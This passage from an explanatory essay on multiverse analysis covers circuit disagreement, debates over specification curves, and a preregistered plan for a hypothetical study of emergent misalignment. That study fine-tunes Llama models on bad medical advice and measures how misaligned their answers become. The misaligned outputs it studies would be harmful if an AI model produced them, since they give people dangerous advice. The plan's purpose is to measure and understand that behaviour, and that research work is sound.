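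Mahale therefore also compared circuits of equal size and found that 27.5% of pairs disagreed, compared with 42.3% for random circuits. When the claim covered only the layers, 27.1% disagreed. These averages include the very large circuits, which never disagree. Without them, Mahale's figures imply that about 45% of equal-sized pairs disagree, compared with about 70% for random circuits. The discovered circuits are informative, but an analyst who reports only one of them leaves out a lot of uncertainty.

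No single choice was responsible for the disagreement. The metric used to score circuits had the most influence, but 59.4% of all pairs still disagreed when it was held constant. The percentages also depend on which specifications yielded a circuit. One of the four metrics almost always did, so it accounted for 52% of the claims rather than its 25% share of the design.

Mahale tested one small model on one task, so the figures may not apply to larger models. A replication on Pythia-160m was preregistered but had not been run when the paper appeared.

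### Disputes over what a multiverse is for

The most obvious objection is that a multiverse can include bad analyses. Linde, Sun and Chan (2026), in *IPMAN*, describe a dispute over a study that ran 3.6 billion specifications and concluded that findings in political science are fragile. Katrin Auspurg replied that many of the specifications were poorly justified, for example because they violated regression assumptions. Without most of these, the estimates were more stable. The original researchers answered that their method lets others see which assumptions matter, which is a more modest claim than that the field lacks robustness.

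Valid analyses can also answer different questions. In *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021) ask when analysis options are truly arbitrary and when one of them is justified. For hidden states, raw cosine mostly measures distance, while centered cosine measures direction from the average prompt. If only one of them predicts misalignment, that is a finding about the model, and pooling the two would make the result look fragile.

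Another objection is that the number of specifications supporting a result isn't the probability that the result is true. In the hurricane data, 1,704 of 1,728 estimates had the predicted sign, but the specifications used the same storms, and the joint test for this pattern gave a p-value of 0.156. An analyst can also change the count by adding near-duplicate specifications, such as several neighboring layers.

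Averaging results across analysis choices can hide a sound result. For example, if similarity at the last prompt token has a correlation of 0.6 with misalignment, and four pooling rules that dilute the signal give 0.1 each, the average is only 0.2. Researchers can avoid this by arguing for a primary analysis in advance and presenting every other result next to the choices that produced it.

Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman (2026), in *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, connect these objections to a disagreement about what multiverses are for. Researchers use them to criticize a study, to persuade readers that a result is robust, or to draw conclusions when they don't know which analysis is best. Rohrer and colleagues consider criticism the original purpose, and Gelman co-authored the 2016 proposal. Persuasion works only if readers accept the list of specifications. One team found that teenagers'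 use of technology had at most a small association with their well-being, but another team ran its own specification curve on the same three datasets, looked at girls and social media, and found a substantial negative association.

They are most doubtful about using a multiverse to draw conclusions, because hundreds of analyses can create a false sense of certainty and can't make up for an unclear question. Linde and colleagues likewise argue that readers need to consider the estimates together with the choices behind them. They cite a review by Martin Modrák in which about a quarter of multiverse analyses focused on the estimates alone.

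*What a multiverse good for anyway?* (2026), a blog post about the paper by Rohrer and colleagues, notes that an AI coding tool can replicate an analysis and then vary its choices with little extra work. Deciding which variations belong together still takes knowledge of the subject. In a similarity study, that is a reason to choose one primary analysis and a short list of alternatives that answer the same question.

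### A filled-in plan

The following plan is for a hypothetical study of emergent misalignment. The study would examine direction, which Li and colleagues did not address when they tested distance.

| Part of the plan | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | After fine-tuning on bad medical advice, do prompts that differ from ordinary prompts in the same direction as the training prompts get more misaligned answers? |
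| Already known | Li and colleagues' results, from uncentered cosine and other prompts |
| Models | Three copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fine-tuned with different random seeds, and three control copies trained on correct answers to the same questions |
| Prompts | 500 new nonmedical prompts on 500 topics, plus 100 on other topics for checking the code and the judge |
| Behavior score | Misalignment from 0 to 100, averaged over 20 answers from each of the three copies |
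| Tokens | Last prompt token, in the original model |
| Mean | Average of 10,000 ordinary chat prompts in the same template |
| Correction | If one coordinate holds over 10% of the variance among the ordinary prompts in any layer used, standardize the coordinates in all of those layers; otherwise none |
| Metric | Cosine similarity to the average training prompt, after the steps above |
| Layer rule | Outputs of layers 11 to 22; divide each layer's cosines by their standard deviation among the ordinary prompts, then average |
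| Unit of splitting | Topic, both for separating the 100 development prompts from the 500 test prompts and for resampling |
| Baselines | Text-embedding similarity, prompt length, a rating of open-endedness, and misalignment in the control copies |
| Primary test | Partial rank correlation between similarity and misalignment, controlling for all four baselines, with a 95% interval from resampling topics |
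| Deviations | Dated list, stating whether the researchers had seen the test scores |

The researchers register the plan before the fine-tuned models answer any test prompt. They can compute the hidden states earlier because the correction rule uses only ordinary prompts, not behavior scores. The primary analysis has nothing to tune, so it can use all 500 test prompts. A study that selected its layer by performance would need nested splitting or a permutation test that repeats the selection.

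With 500 prompts, the study has about a 90% chance of detecting a partial correlation of 0.15. The interval will extend about 0.09 in each direction, so the plan can also specify how to interpret it:

- If the whole interval is above 0, the result supports the prediction.
- If the whole interval is below 0.1, any relationship in the predicted direction is too weak to be of much use.
- Otherwise, the result is inconclusive.

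The alternatives change four choices that the question doesn't settle:

| Choice | Primary analysis | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the mean | One collection of ordinary prompts | A second collection |
| Correction | As the 10% rule decides | The opposite |
| Layers | 11 to 22 | 9 to 24 |
| Behavior score | Average misalignment | Share of answers above a fixed threshold |

Crossing the four choices, each with two options, gives 2⁴ = 16 specifications including the primary one, few enough to print in full. A short list may also be easier for readers. *Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 48 people, who relied less on one extreme AI-generated result when they also saw alternative analyses. Showing more alternatives had diminishing returns.

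Uncentered cosine and the average over prompt tokens measure different things, so the plan lists them as separate secondary analyses. It also includes a plot of the correlation at every layer and repeats the primary correlation for the control copies, without using their own score as a baseline. If similarity predicts misalignment equally well in the controls, the harmful answers in the training data are probably not what makes those prompts vulnerable.

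Researchers can check each of the four choices by comparing eight pairs of specifications that differ only in that choice. Suppose the primary correlation is 0.20, but switching to the second collection of ordinary prompts lowers the correlation to about 0.05 in most pairs. The preregistered test has still succeeded, but the researchers should state in the abstract that the result depends on which prompts define the mean. They would then need to find out how the two collections differ before anyone uses the score to choose prompts for safety testing.
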